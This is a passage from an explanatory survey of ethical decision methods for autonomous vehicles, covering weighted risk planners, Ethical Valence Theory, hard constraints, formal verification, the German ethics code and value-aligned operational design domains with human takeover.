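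For weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the RMS difference is 0.189 and the square root in the denominator is 0.577, so their ratio is 0.327. The smallest weight is 0.6 of its ideal value. The result is (1 − 0.327) × 0.6, or about 0.40. Suryana and colleagues report 0.487, which the formula gives if the denominator is 1.

The discrepancy does not affect which trajectory is chosen. The balance function B depends only on the weights, so once those are fixed, it multiplies every trajectory's score by the same number. The paper suggests that designers who want strict legal compliance may sometimes have to adjust B as well as the weights. Adjusting B would change the scores but not the choice, unless the designers also used the scores to choose the weights. A cyclist with a weight of 0.01 has almost no influence over the choice, however low B is.

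B does matter when the system compares a score with a fixed threshold. The weighted average cannot exceed 1, so with B at 0.40 or 0.487 no trajectory's balanced score can reach 0.7. A supervisor that applied the alarm to the balanced score would raise it even for a trajectory that satisfied everyone completely.

A high score also doesn't show that a vehicle tracks anyone's reasons. A car that overtakes every cyclist the same way may score well on an otherwise empty road by luck. To test tracking, researchers would have to change the reasons, for example by making the cyclist more nervous, and see whether the car's behavior changed. They would also have to ask real cyclists and drivers whether the functions represent their reasons, which Suryana and colleagues leave to future studies.

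The score may still be useful to regulators. They could apply it to a planned trajectory without seeing the manufacturer's source code, or infer from a choice which weights could have produced it. Because many weightings lead to the same choice, this inference yields a range of weights.

### Claims of different strength

*Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) develops Ethical Valence Theory for situations where every available action causes harm or breaks a traffic rule. Each road user has a claim to safety that the vehicle must consider, and the claim is stronger the more severely a collision would injure them. Each also has a valence, which reflects how acceptable society finds it to put that person's claim first. A moral profile determines how the vehicle settles conflicts between claims.

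The paper gives two sample profiles. Under "risk-averse altruism", the car protects the person with the highest valence unless doing so puts its own passengers at severe risk. Under "threshold egoism", it protects its passengers unless doing so puts someone with a higher valence at severe risk. Severe risk means a change of speed on impact above a fixed limit, such as 6.94 m/s for a pedestrian or 7.78 m/s for the occupants of a car in a frontal crash.

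In the worked example, the car must hit another car, a young pedestrian or a wall. The pedestrian has the highest valence, followed by the people in the other car and then the car's own passengers. At 15 m/s, hitting the wall would put the passengers at severe risk, so a car with the altruistic profile hits the pedestrian to protect them. A car with the egoistic profile hits the wall, because hitting the pedestrian or the other car would put someone with a higher valence than its passengers at severe risk. At 7.5 m/s, the altruistic car hits the wall and the egoistic car hits the pedestrian.

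Each profile works as defined, but its name is a poor guide to what the car will do. The threshold also means that a tiny difference in impact speed can change the outcome. Under the altruistic profile, the car spares the child if it would hit the wall at 7.7 m/s, but not at 7.9 m/s.

The choice of valences is equally contentious. The sample ranking puts young pedestrians first, then old ones, and adult passengers last. Evans and colleagues note that Germany's ethics commission on automated driving prohibits distinctions based on age, gender or physical and mental constitution, and suggest that categories such as "cyclist" and "pedestrian" might be acceptable instead. Even distinctions based on people's own choices can be problematic. If a car must hit one of two motorcyclists and hits the one wearing a helmet because that rider is likely to suffer less, riders have a reason not to wear helmets,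 but hitting the one without a helmet appears to punish that rider for breaking the law.

### When claims become weights

In the 2020 theory, the vehicle considers each person's claim separately, so small harms to many people cannot together outweigh a serious harm to one. *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2023) relaxed this restriction. It turned valences into numerical weights and offered several decision rules, including a utilitarian one that minimises the weighted sum of everyone's expected harm.

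The 2020 figures show what this rule would do. Harm there is the change in a road user's speed on impact, multiplied by a factor for vulnerability. Expected harm also allows for the chance that the manoeuvre goes slightly wrong. At 15 m/s, the figures are:

| Action | Own passengers | Other car | Pedestrian | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit the other car | 7.02 | 15.12 | 1.57 | 23.71 |
| Hit the pedestrian | 2.46 | 1.68 | 12.57 | 16.71 |
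| Hit the wall | 12.64 | 0 | 1.57 | 14.21 |

With equal weights, the car hits the wall. If its passengers have a weight above about 1.25 and everyone else has a weight of 1, it hits the pedestrian. The figures also count harm once per vehicle, although the car carries three people and the other car two. Counting each occupant separately seems like a technical choice, but it makes hitting the pedestrian the best option even with equal weights.

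Another of the 2023 rules draws on the philosopher John Rawls. The car must follow the traffic code and must not endanger people who had no part in creating the situation. It then minimises the largest expected harm to anyone, as long as the harm to the others stays below a danger threshold. On the unweighted figures, this step alone would favour hitting the pedestrian, because 12.57 is less than 12.64. The 2020 paper calls its estimate of vulnerability imperfect, and a 1% error would be enough to reverse that choice.

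The later version also applies the weights to ordinary driving. The planner's penalty for getting close to someone grows with the strength of that person's claim relative to the passengers'. The car would then slow down or leave more space for a person with a stronger claim long before a collision became likely. This makes the theory more useful, but any bias in the valences would affect every journey, not just rare crashes.

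### Sharing risk fairly

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, ask how much risk each person should bear. Suppose a car is driving between a lorry and a cyclist. Moving towards the lorry increases the risk to the car's passengers, and moving towards the cyclist increases the risk to the cyclist. The car has to choose a position even if no collision is expected.

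Risk here is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go. The harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, comes from a statistical model of American crash data and depends on mass, speed, angle and area of impact. The model leaves out age, gender and damage to property. When a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle, the model assigns 94% of the change in speed to the cyclist because of the difference in mass.

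The planner generates many trajectories and puts aside those that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, if it has others. It then adds up costs for risk, travel progress and comfort. If no valid trajectory remains, only risk counts. The risk cost combines four principles:

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

- **J_B, total risk:** the average risk to all road users.
- **J_E, equality:** the average difference in risk between each pair of road users.
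- **J_M, the worst-off:** the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power γ of at least 1.
- **J_R, responsibility:** a deduction for the risk to people who are themselves responsible for it, for example because they broke a traffic rule.

The printed equation repeats J_B in the last term, but the text makes clear that it should be J_R.

The equality principle protects the cyclist when a planner that minimises only the passenger's risk would not. Suppose that driving nearer the lorry gives the passenger and the cyclist a risk of 3 in 1,000 each, while driving nearer the cyclist gives the passenger a risk of 1 in 1,000 and the cyclist 4 in 1,000. The second position has a lower average risk, 2.5 in 1,000 instead of 3, but the two people's risks differ by 3 in 1,000 instead of 0. If average risk and equality have equal weight and the worst possible harm is the same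 in both positions, the planner moves nearer the lorry.

But the same weights favour a third position in which both risks are 4. Its cost is 4, compared with 5.5 for the position in which the passenger's risk is 1 and the cyclist's is 4. The planner would quadruple the passenger's risk without making the cyclist any safer. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. With equal weights, adding a small risk to whoever is safest always reduces the equality cost by twice as much as it raises the average risk. A designer can avoid levelling down by giving equality less than half the weight of average risk.

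Equal weights do not give the principles equal influence either, and the choice of γ can matter far more than the choice of weights. If a cyclist faces a harm of 0.9 with a probability of 0.001, the risk is 0.0009. The worst-off term does not depend on the probability, so it is 0.9 if γ is 1, 0.35 if γ is 10, and about 0.005 if γ is 50.

The responsibility term can also reward the planner for putting someone at greater risk, although Geisslinger and colleagues say that the planner will never try to increase a responsible person's risk without some benefit. This happens because the formula divides the total-risk term by the number of road users but does not divide the responsibility term. With two road users, the first term adds half of the risk to a pedestrian who is 60% responsible and the second subtracts 60% of it, so the sum falls as the pedestrian's risk rises. Dividing both terms by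 the number of road users would fix this.

The researchers tested the planner with equal weights in 2,000 simulated scenarios, comparing it with a selfish planner that considered only its own vehicle's risk and a standard one that ignored risk. They compared the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. The ethical planner exposed its own vehicle to risks similar to those under the selfish planner, but exposed others, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to considerably lower risks. In the simulated crashes, however, pedestrians and cyclists suffered about the same total harm under both planners. There were few crashes, so this comparison is weak evidence either way. The test left out the responsibility principle because the simulated road users did not react to the car.

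### The criticism and later work

Lando Kirchmair and Norbert Paulo, who write about the regulation of self-driving cars, criticised the planner in 2023. In Suryana and colleagues' summary, the objection is that such models do not make clear how designers select ethical principles and resolve conflicts between them, or how the decisions fit legal and social expectations. The first two points are fair. The 2022 paper gives reasons for each principle, but it leaves the weights that resolve the conflicts to a future social consensus.

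Two dissertations from the same project go further. In one, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger (2024) derived the weights from participants' preferences in a survey called the Ethical Vehicle Experiment. The weights therefore come from people other than the programmer, but this does not explain why these principles are the right ones to ask about, or why a majority's preferences should bind a cyclist who disagrees.

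In *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems*, Poszler (2024) derives requirements for a decision model from regulations, technical standards and ethics guidelines. She separates hazardous situations, where only people's physical safety counts, from ordinary ones, where comfort and travel time count too. She also allows departures from equal risk when they lower the risk to everyone, which partly answers the levelling-down objection. For conflicts between principles, she suggests that people accept trade-offs, rank the principles or assign weights, in line with society's values but within the law.

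According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026), existing planners usually treat risk as potential harm to the automated vehicle itself. The paper proposes a planner that can switch between the perspectives of all road users. Engineers could use it to assess a manoeuvre from a cyclist's perspective, but someone still has to decide how much each perspective counts.

### Who sets the weights

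These methods give the decision to different people. With multi-attribute utility, each stakeholder can supply their own preferences, which helps compare views but doesn't settle whose preferences the car will use. Suryana and colleagues start with equal weights and call for research on better ones. In Ethical Valence Theory, experts design the profiles, and public opinion surveys inform the valences. Evans and colleagues suggest calibrating the weights on standard cases with agreed outcomes, so whoever selects the cases would largely determine the weights.

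Geisslinger and colleagues want a consensus among all road users but also think it important to let users choose. These aims conflict. Their own argument for a fair planner is that passengers have an incentive to ride in cars that protect them whatever the risk to others, and a cyclist outside cannot change the car's settings.

Hölzer (2025) reports in *Enter Technico* that Kirchmair and Paulo have since argued in a book that the public must decide whom self-driving cars should save. A public decision would have more legitimacy than a manufacturer's. But besides the weights, the public would have to decide the penalty curves, the value of γ and how to count passengers, because each can change the outcome. Few people could judge these settings from a formula, so a consultation would have to show them what the car does under each one.

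Adding up the scores also hides who loses. A trajectory that satisfies the policymaker, the driver and the cyclist at 0.7 each has the same average as one that scores 0.9 for the first two and 0.3 for the cyclist. An alarm set just above 0.7 on that average would treat the two alike. Engineers can see the difference if the vehicle records each person's score separately, but a planner that uses only the total will rank them equally.

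## Setting limits that may not be traded away

In a weighted sum, a large enough gain for some people makes up for any loss to someone else. Some losses seem unsuitable for such a trade. In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, the philosopher Kauppinen imagines a driver who must run one of two equal risks: permanently damaging a cyclist's arm, or starting a rockslide that would destroy a thousand people's parked cars without hurting anyone. Kauppinen thinks the driver should let the rocks fall. A planner could reach the same verdict by valuing an arm at 1,001 cars, but it would then sacrifice the arm to save 1,002. A moral boundary would protect the arm however many parked cars were at risk.

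A very heavy weight can look much like a boundary. Suppose a planner adds 1 penalty point for each second of delay and 1,000 points for each metre by which the car comes closer than 1.5 metres to a cyclist. On a road where the car can leave only 1.49 metres, passing adds 10 points, so the car passes if it would otherwise wait more than ten seconds. With a weight of a million, it passes only if it would otherwise wait nearly three hours, so in practice it never passes. The difference between a weight and a boundary matters more when a harm is serious but unlikely. If the penalty for a collision is a million points, a 1 in 100,000 chance of one adds 10 points, and the car will accept that chance to save eleven seconds.

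In a ranked rulebook, as with a strict boundary, no lower rule can outweigh the top one. But when every option breaks the top rule, a ranking selects the option that breaks it least, whereas a strict boundary rules out every option.

### A constraint in the motion planner

Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, build boundaries into the software that computes steering and braking. This software gives each possible path a cost, for example

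J = C₁ Σ e(i)² + C₂ Σ |δ(j+1) − δ(j)|

Here e(i) is the car's distance from its intended path at moment i, and δ(j) is the steering angle at moment j. The controller chooses the commands with the lowest J. A higher C₂ makes the steering gentler but lets the car stray further from its path. A constraint limits the search to certain paths, such as those that avoid every obstacle or stay on the right side of a double yellow line.

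Suppose a parked van juts into the lane and the car has three possible paths, with invented costs:

| Path | Cost J | Hits the van | Crosses the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 0 | yes | no |
| Gentle curve over the line | 6 | no | yes |
| Tight swerve within the lane | 9 | no | no |

The car drives into the van when it has no constraints, because that path has the lowest penalty. A constraint against collisions makes it take the gentle curve instead, and adding a second constraint against crossing the line makes it take the tight swerve.

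Gerdes and Thornton compare costs to consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, and constraints to deontological ethics, which judges them by rules. They also avoid simply making a collision a million times more costly than a jerk of the steering wheel, because a cost vastly greater than the others can make the calculation unstable and produce extreme or rapidly changing commands.

They suggest constraining collisions rather than injuries because a laser scanner gives a car a much poorer picture of other people than a human driver has. The car may detect something in its path without knowing how severe the injuries from a collision would be.

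### A filter on whole journeys

A motion planner looks only a few seconds ahead, so it can respect every constraint and still have taken the car down a street full of schoolchildren. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, apply limits to the whole journey. Their program starts with a Markov decision process, a model that lists the states the car can be in, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each step. A policy assigns an action to every state. The program looks for the policy π with the highest expected reward V among those that pass a moral test ρ:

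maximise V(π) subject to ρ(π)

The researchers offer three tests, each a simplified version of an ethical theory:

- **Forbidden states (divine command theory):** No action may have any chance of leading to a forbidden state.
- **Duties (W. D. Ross's theory of prima facie duties):** Neglecting a duty incurs a penalty, and the expected total for the journey must stay within a fixed tolerance.
- **Examples (virtue ethics):** The car may do only what a morally exemplary driver did in the same state.

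They tried these tests in a simulated city. On each road, the car finds few pedestrians (80% of the time) or many (20%), then drives 10 mph below the speed limit, at the limit or 10 mph above it. The reward depends on travel time, so a car with no moral test always speeds. The strictest version of the first test forbids speeding on any road and driving at the limit where there are many pedestrians.

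On a mile of city street with a 25 mph limit, ignoring acceleration, the unrestricted car takes 103 seconds. The restricted car takes 144 seconds if there are few pedestrians and 240 if there are many, for an average of 163, or 59% longer. On a mile of highway with a 75 mph limit, the same restrictions add only 17% to the travel time.

Svegliato and colleagues use the term "price of morality" for the reward a car gives up by complying with its moral limits. The table shows this loss for three journeys, as a percentage of the reward the unrestricted car earns.

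| Moral test | Journey 1 | Journey 2 | Journey 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No speeding | 14.6 | 15.3 | 20.1 |
| No speeding, and slower among many pedestrians | 21.1 | 22.4 | 27.9 |
| Duties, lowest tolerance | 16.1 | 16.5 | 24.3 |
| Duties, highest tolerance | 7.9 | 7.2 | 18.9 |
| Imitate a cautious driver | 21.1 | 22.4 | 27.9 |
| Imitate a cautious driver who also avoids highways and crowded places | 40.9 | 94.4 | 30.3 |

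About 70% of the loss in the second row comes from obeying the speed limit, so any lawful car would incur it. Slowing down for pedestrians accounts for only 7 or 8 percentage points. Imitating a cautious driver results in exactly the same loss, so two very different ethical theories can lead to the same driving.

The test based on duties permits a limited amount of risk, and the program uses that allowance to save time. In one simulated journey, the car kept to careful speeds except on the first road, where it sometimes exceeded the speed limit and drove at the limit even among many pedestrians. The people on that road therefore bore nearly all of the permitted risk.

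Seven experts in planning and robotics also tried two ways of programming the car to make at most one careless choice of speed per journey on average, and never to speed among many pedestrians. Defining duties and a tolerance took them 24 minutes on average, and all the resulting policies met the requirements and were as fast as possible. Adjusting the rewards took 45 minutes, and most of the policies were too slow or too careless. This suggests that a separate limit is easier to get right than a weight, although seven people is a very small sample.

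### Proving that an agent chooses the least unethical plan

Neither method shows that the finished program will do what its designers intended. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) proves that an agent always chooses the plan it believes is the most ethical available. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues) shows how an earlier prototype works in an unmanned aircraft.

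In one scenario, the aircraft's brakes fail on a runway while a crewed aircraft is crossing ahead. The agent's normal plans no longer apply, so it gets new ones from a separate planner. The planner labels each plan with the ethical concerns it might violate. The designers have ranked these concerns by number, with 4 being the most serious.

| Plan | Concerns at risk |
|---|---|
| Turn left | damage to itself (1), hitting the runway lights (2) |
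| Turn right | damage to itself (1), hitting a member of staff (3) |
| Continue straight on | hitting the crewed aircraft (4) |

The agent compares the most serious concern in each plan and turns left. It would endanger the staff member only if it believed every other plan was at least as bad, so it is more like a rulebook than a strict boundary.

The proof uses model checking, an exhaustive search through everything a system can do. Ordinary model checking examines a model of the system, as *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) explains, but this version examines the possible runs of the actual program. Dennis and colleagues applied it to another scenario, in which an approaching aircraft may keep blocking the agent's attempts to avoid it. The check covered every order in which the agent's plans could succeed or fail. It confirmed that whenever the agent believes its chosen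 plan violates a concern, the agent also believes that every plan it has not yet tried violates one at least as serious. Checking each of four such properties took 21 to 25 seconds and covered 54 states. The researchers leave open how well the method would scale to larger systems.

The guarantee covers the agent's reasoning but not the information it receives. If the planner overlooked the member of staff, turning right would seem to risk only damage to the aircraft itself, so the agent would turn right and the proof would still be correct. The agent also considers only whether a plan might violate a concern, not how likely or severe the violation would be.

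According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), the method assumes that the agent's normal operation is already ethical and applies ethical reasoning only in exceptional circumstances. This is a serious limitation for cars, because conflicts such as the one with the cyclist arise during normal driving. Later work by Ghosh and Smith, described in *Formal Raising* (2026), comes closer to a strict boundary. It classifies actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden, and uses model checking to analyse a drone's behaviour.

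### The German ethics code

In 2017, a commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry published 20 ethical rules for automated driving. Three of its limits are particularly relevant to planners.

**Human life comes before animals and property.** If an accident is unavoidable, the car must allow harm to animals or damage to property if that prevents injury to people. Designers can write this rule as a ranking or a constraint, and it is consistent with Kauppinen's verdict on the parked cars. Read strictly, it would also require a car to destroy an electricity substation if that would save a pedestrian from a bruise.

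**The car may not select victims by personal features such as age or gender.** Designers cannot write this as a constraint on the car's path, because it concerns the reasons for choosing the path. They can test it by swapping the ages of two simulated pedestrians and checking that the car behaves the same way. Removing age from the software may not be enough. A program that predicts injuries from each pedestrian's estimated weight could still treat children differently, because they weigh less.

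The commission held that a true dilemma, a choice between one human life and another, depends on the particular situation, and that nobody can program the choice in a way that is ethically beyond question. If programmers write no instructions for such cases, the car will still do something, and the outcome will depend on how the rest of the software happens to behave.

The commission also prohibited offsetting victims against one another, but said that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries in general may be justifiable. It added that those who create a risk must not sacrifice uninvolved people. In Kauppinen's example, three students race over a wall into the path of a truck, and the driver can avoid them only by swerving onto a footpath and endangering a man walking to work. Swerving would put fewer people at risk, but Kauppinen thinks it would be wrong because the students created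 the danger.

### When every option crosses a boundary

If the parked van juts out a little further, the tight swerve hits it too. Every path then breaks a constraint, so the planner has no solution. Gerdes and Thornton point out that this becomes more likely with every constraint designers add.

Their remedy is a "soft" constraint, which holds as long as the car can satisfy all its constraints. When it cannot, the software replaces the constraint with a very high penalty. If the penalty is 1,000 points for hitting the van and 10 for crossing the line, the car crosses the line. This result is sensible, but the method turns the limit back into a large penalty in the situations where people most need to know what the car will do.

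Under the rulebooks of Censi and colleagues, the car can always choose an action, but only because nothing is absolutely forbidden. Another approach is to forbid only harm beyond the unavoidable minimum. *Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games* (2019) describes a potential Mercedes-Benz policy under which a car may not cause any passenger deaths beyond those it cannot prevent. If every action would kill at least one passenger, an action that kills exactly one is within the limit, so the car always has a permitted option. However, the minimum depends on who is making the decision. If two Mercedes cars decided together and applied the policy to their combined passengers, it could allow them to sacrifice one passenger in the first car to save two in the second, which the policy was meant to prevent.

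In *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement*, Wu and Lyu (2026) aim to stop cars from freezing when their rules conflict, and cite reports of robotaxis blocking ambulances. They write the rules in signal temporal logic, which extends operators such as "always" and "eventually" to measured quantities such as distance. Each rule φ gets a score ρ, which is negative if the car breaks the rule. If the required distance is 2 metres, for example, passing at 1.5 metres scores −0.5.

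The designers divide the rules into negotiable and non-negotiable ones. When the rules conflict, the program gives each negotiable rule an allowance δ and makes the total as small as possible:

minimise Σ δ(φ), where ρ(φ) ≥ −δ(φ) for negotiable rules and ρ(φ) ≥ 0 for the others

In one simulation, the car is waiting at a red light when an out-of-control vehicle approaches from behind. With this step alone, the car moves slightly into the emergency lane, which breaks the rules as little as possible but does not get the car out of danger quickly.

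A second step therefore allows a larger total violation and looks for ways to reduce risk. The risk to each road user is the probability of a collision multiplied by its severity and the person's vulnerability, which is 0.91 for a pedestrian and 0.40 for someone in a car. The program keeps the options where no one's risk can be reduced without increasing someone else's. In the simulation, the car then accelerates and moves further into the emergency lane, which is safer than the option with the smallest violation.

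The method still depends on several moral choices. The first step adds up all the violations, so if the program measures both in metres, coming one metre too close to a cyclist counts the same as going one metre into the emergency lane. In both of Wu and Lyu's simulations, the only non-negotiable rule is to stay within the drivable area, so the required distances from pedestrians and cyclists are negotiable. The second step allows 4 units of violation beyond the minimum. If these are metres, they could reduce two required distances of 2 metres to zero, leaving only the risk calculation to protect the people involved. Finally, the program chooses the remaining option closest to what the car's ordinary controller would have done, so a criterion with no moral significance can decide who bears the risk.

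### When every action carries some risk

Kauppinen notes that heavy vehicles moving at speed among people will always pose some threat. Svegliato and colleagues' first test requires the probability of reaching a forbidden state to be exactly zero. This works in their simulation because the forbidden states are speeds, which the car controls. If hitting a pedestrian were a forbidden state, every road would carry some small probability of reaching it, so the car could comply only by never setting off.

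The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith argued in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) that the obvious remedy, allowing risks below a threshold, leads to contradictory advice. In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot the skier. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to kill an innocent person might allow the shot if the skier is very unlikely to be innocent. Now suppose there are two such skiers, each threatening a different group. Each skier's probability of being innocent may be just below the threshold, while the probability that at least one is innocent is above it. The rule then permits each shot on its own but forbids firing both.

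The same problem arises in ordinary driving. Suppose a manoeuvre is permitted if its chance of seriously injuring someone is below 1 in a million, and overtaking a cyclist carries a chance of 0.8 in a million. If the risks are independent, they add up as follows:

| Number of cyclists overtaken | Chance of at least one serious injury |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 in a million |
| 2 | 1.6 in a million |
| 1,000 | 0.08% |
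| 1,000,000 | 55% |

Every overtaking manoeuvre is permitted, but two together exceed the threshold. A large fleet that overtakes a million cyclists will probably injure someone seriously.

Designers could apply the threshold to the whole journey. The car could then overtake one cyclist but not a second, although the second manoeuvre is no more dangerous than the first. The same problem would arise over two journeys. Applying the threshold to all million manoeuvres would limit each to a risk of about one in a trillion, effectively banning overtaking.

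A defender of absolute limits can reply that a boundary protects individuals, so the risk to each person is what matters. On this view, if the fleet overtakes a million different cyclists, none of them bears a risk above 1 in a million, and the car has wronged nobody. This is a reasonable answer to the case of the two skiers, since each has a separate claim not to be shot. It works less well on the road, where the same person may face the risk repeatedly. If ten such cars overtake a commuter on each of 220 working days, the commuter has about a 1 in 570 chance of serious injury over the year. The total risk passes the threshold with the second car on the first morning, and no car has a record of how many others have passed. Under this reasoning, a policy that will probably injure someone is also acceptable, as long as nobody can tell in advance who it will be.

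A threshold is more defensible if risks below it still count. Geisslinger and colleagues' planner sets a maximum acceptable risk and also penalizes smaller risks. A car would then leave a cyclist more room when it easily could, even if a closer pass was within the limit. *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations* (Thornton, 2018) describes a method, tested on a closed course, that adjusts the car's speed according to the estimated probability that a pedestrian will cross.

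Absolute limits are easier to apply to a car's conduct than to the results of that conduct. A car can obey a ban on exceeding 20 mph outside a school, or a ban on using a pedestrian's age in its decisions, without predicting what anyone else will do. A car that obeys both bans may still hit a child who runs into the road, so designers also have to decide how much of that risk to accept.

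## Limiting what the vehicle may decide alone

Designers can limit what a vehicle may decide without asking a person, in addition to setting limits on its actions, such as a 20 mph maximum outside a school. For example, they might let a vehicle delay its passenger by a few minutes to save fuel, but not let it decide on its own to cross a double yellow line. The value-aligned operational design domain (VODD) of Rakow and colleagues adds such limits to an ordinary ODD. It specifies which goals the vehicle may trade off and when it must pass the decision to someone else.

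### Scope and domain

A VODD has two parts, a scope and a domain. The scope lists the goals that the vehicle may sacrifice on its own and ranks them by importance, though it may leave some unranked. The domain sets the conditions for using that scope. Entry conditions must hold before the vehicle starts using the scope, and invariant conditions must hold throughout its use. Exit conditions end its use and specify where control passes next, such as to the driver, a remote operator, or another VODD with different priorities. Each condition also specifies how confident the software must be before it acts.

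Rakow and colleagues give an example for a motorway:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Scope | Reduce emissions, minimise travel time and support smooth traffic flow, all unranked |
| Entry | The vehicle does not plan to leave the motorway within 60 seconds |
| Invariants | It is on the motorway in normal traffic, does not plan to leave within 30 seconds, and is still heading for location Z |
| First exit | At 85% confidence that the trip will take over 20% longer, it asks for the driver's input |
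| Second exit | At 70% confidence that it must leave the motorway within 30 seconds, it transfers control |

Safety is not in the scope, so the vehicle may not sacrifice it for any of the three goals.

Suppose a 100 km trip takes 60 minutes at 100 km/h. The driver's tolerance of 20% lets the vehicle add up to 12 minutes for the other two goals. To reduce emissions, it may slow to a steady speed of about 83 km/h without asking anyone. At 80 km/h the trip would take 75 minutes, so the vehicle would have to ask first.

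At 100 km/h, the vehicle covers about 1.7 km in 60 seconds and 0.8 km in 30. If it plans to leave at a junction 1.2 km ahead, it is not allowed to enter the VODD, but it may stay if it is already there. The gap between the two time limits keeps it from switching in and out whenever its estimate changes by a few seconds.

The confidence levels can matter as much as the limits. If the software estimates an 80% chance of exceeding the 12-minute limit, the vehicle does not ask the driver, who will probably arrive late without having had a say. If a jam is forming beyond the next junction and the estimate reaches 85% just after the vehicle passes that junction, the vehicle asks when it is too late to take the detour. A lower threshold would prevent this but interrupt the driver more often.

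A VODD could also cover the road with double yellow lines. Designers could include punctuality in the scope but leave out staying within the lines. The vehicle would wait behind the cyclist and offer the driver the decision once the delay became too long. *Elements Of Legislation For Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) quotes a European Commission report that gives three options. Lawmakers could change the traffic rules, let automated cars disobey them, or have the cars give up control so that a person can decide to disobey. This use of a VODD resembles the third option, which spares the manufacturer from programming a violation, but the cyclist may experience the same manoeuvre.

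The idea of a moral counterpart to the ODD goes back at least to Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues' *Meaningful human control* (2021). Their "moral operational design domain" covers what a system ought to do as well as what it can do. For instance, a hammer can serve as a weapon, but people ought to use it on nails. They expected the domain's boundaries to remain blurred, because people disagree about morality and much of it cannot be quantified. They therefore wanted humans to decide when a system should depart from those boundaries. In 2023, Rakow and Schwammberger called for "moral operational domains", which would specify the moral decisions an agent may or must make in a given situation. The VODD turns the idea of a moral domain into conditions that a computer can check. A figure such as 20% makes the boundary precise, but people can still disagree about whether it is in the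 right place.

### Noticing, resolving and transferring a conflict

To work within a VODD, a vehicle must be able to detect a conflict, resolve it if the scope allows, and otherwise transfer it. Resolving and transferring both depend on detection. If the software does not detect that spray from the road bothers a cyclist, it cannot consider whether to resolve the conflict or transfer it.

For the third ability, Rakow and colleagues propose a separate transfer component. It estimates the last moment at which an answer would still be useful and prepares a fallback manoeuvre in case none arrives. Suppose the vehicle asks whether to leave the motorway at a junction 30 seconds away to avoid a jam. If it needs 12 seconds to change lanes and slow down, the driver has 18 seconds to answer. If the driver needs 8 of those to understand the question, 10 remain to decide. Without an answer, the vehicle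 might stay on the motorway.

The component also has to explain the conflict to whoever takes over. The explanation draws on the conflict model, so it covers the vehicle's goals, its beliefs about the situation, and the likely actions of the vehicle and others. It should suit what the recipient already knows. A driver who has been watching a film may first need to be told that there is a cyclist ahead. When only seconds are available, the explanation must leave out most details, and what is left out can influence the recipient's decision. A driver who reads "You will be 12 minutes late. Overtake?" may decide differently from one who also reads that overtaking means crossing a solid line.

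Finally, the vehicle stores new and unresolved conflicts in a database, which rule-making authorities can use to improve the rules. For example, if many vehicles recorded being stuck behind cyclists travelling at 12 mph, British lawmakers might reconsider the 10 mph limit in the solid-line exception. Rakow and colleagues leave open how vehicles should adapt to new rules, but suggest that changing the entry and exit conditions might be enough in some cases.

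### How quickly drivers take over

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) covers 520 mean or median takeover times from 129 studies, almost all of which used driving simulators. Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent and when they heard or felt the request instead of only seeing it. They were slower when holding a device such as a phone.

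In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) report an average of 2.72 seconds across these results. The averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, so it partly reflects how long people wait when nothing is urgent. Simulator results may also differ from those on the road. In 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported from real cars, the average was 1.14 seconds.

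Average takeover times are a poor basis for design because some drivers need much longer. In the experiments that Liang and colleagues compare, the recommended warning times range from 5 to 15 seconds. A common choice is 7 seconds, but in one experiment drivers given that long had little awareness of the situation around them. Liang and colleagues propose predicting how long each driver will need and adding a buffer. The recommended times they compare left an average buffer of 6 seconds on top of a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. Warning drivers too early can also cause problems, because they may mistake the request for a false alarm.

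The 30 seconds in the motorway example is long by these standards. However, the review measures takeover time only up to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking, typically when the brake pedal has moved more than 10%. A driver can steer or brake long before working out whether a cyclist's stress justifies breaking the law.

In an emergency, there is no time even for the first movement. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 38 metres in 2.72 seconds. If a dog ran out 10 metres ahead, the car would reach it in 0.7 seconds. Rakow and Schwammberger argued that an agent without moral guidance would most likely behave badly in such cases. Choosing the fallback manoeuvre is also a moral decision. Braking in the lane may hit the dog, while swerving may endanger an oncoming driver. Designers have to choose between them in advance, even if they would prefer to leave the choice to a person.

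### Robotaxis and remote staff

A robotaxi has no driver, and its passenger may be asleep or unable to drive. The passenger could still answer some questions, and AIhub suggests that the vehicle defer to either the passenger or a fleet management system. This works well for choosing between saving fuel and arriving early, but less well for deciding whether to overtake a cyclist, because the passenger gains from overtaking and the cyclist has no say.

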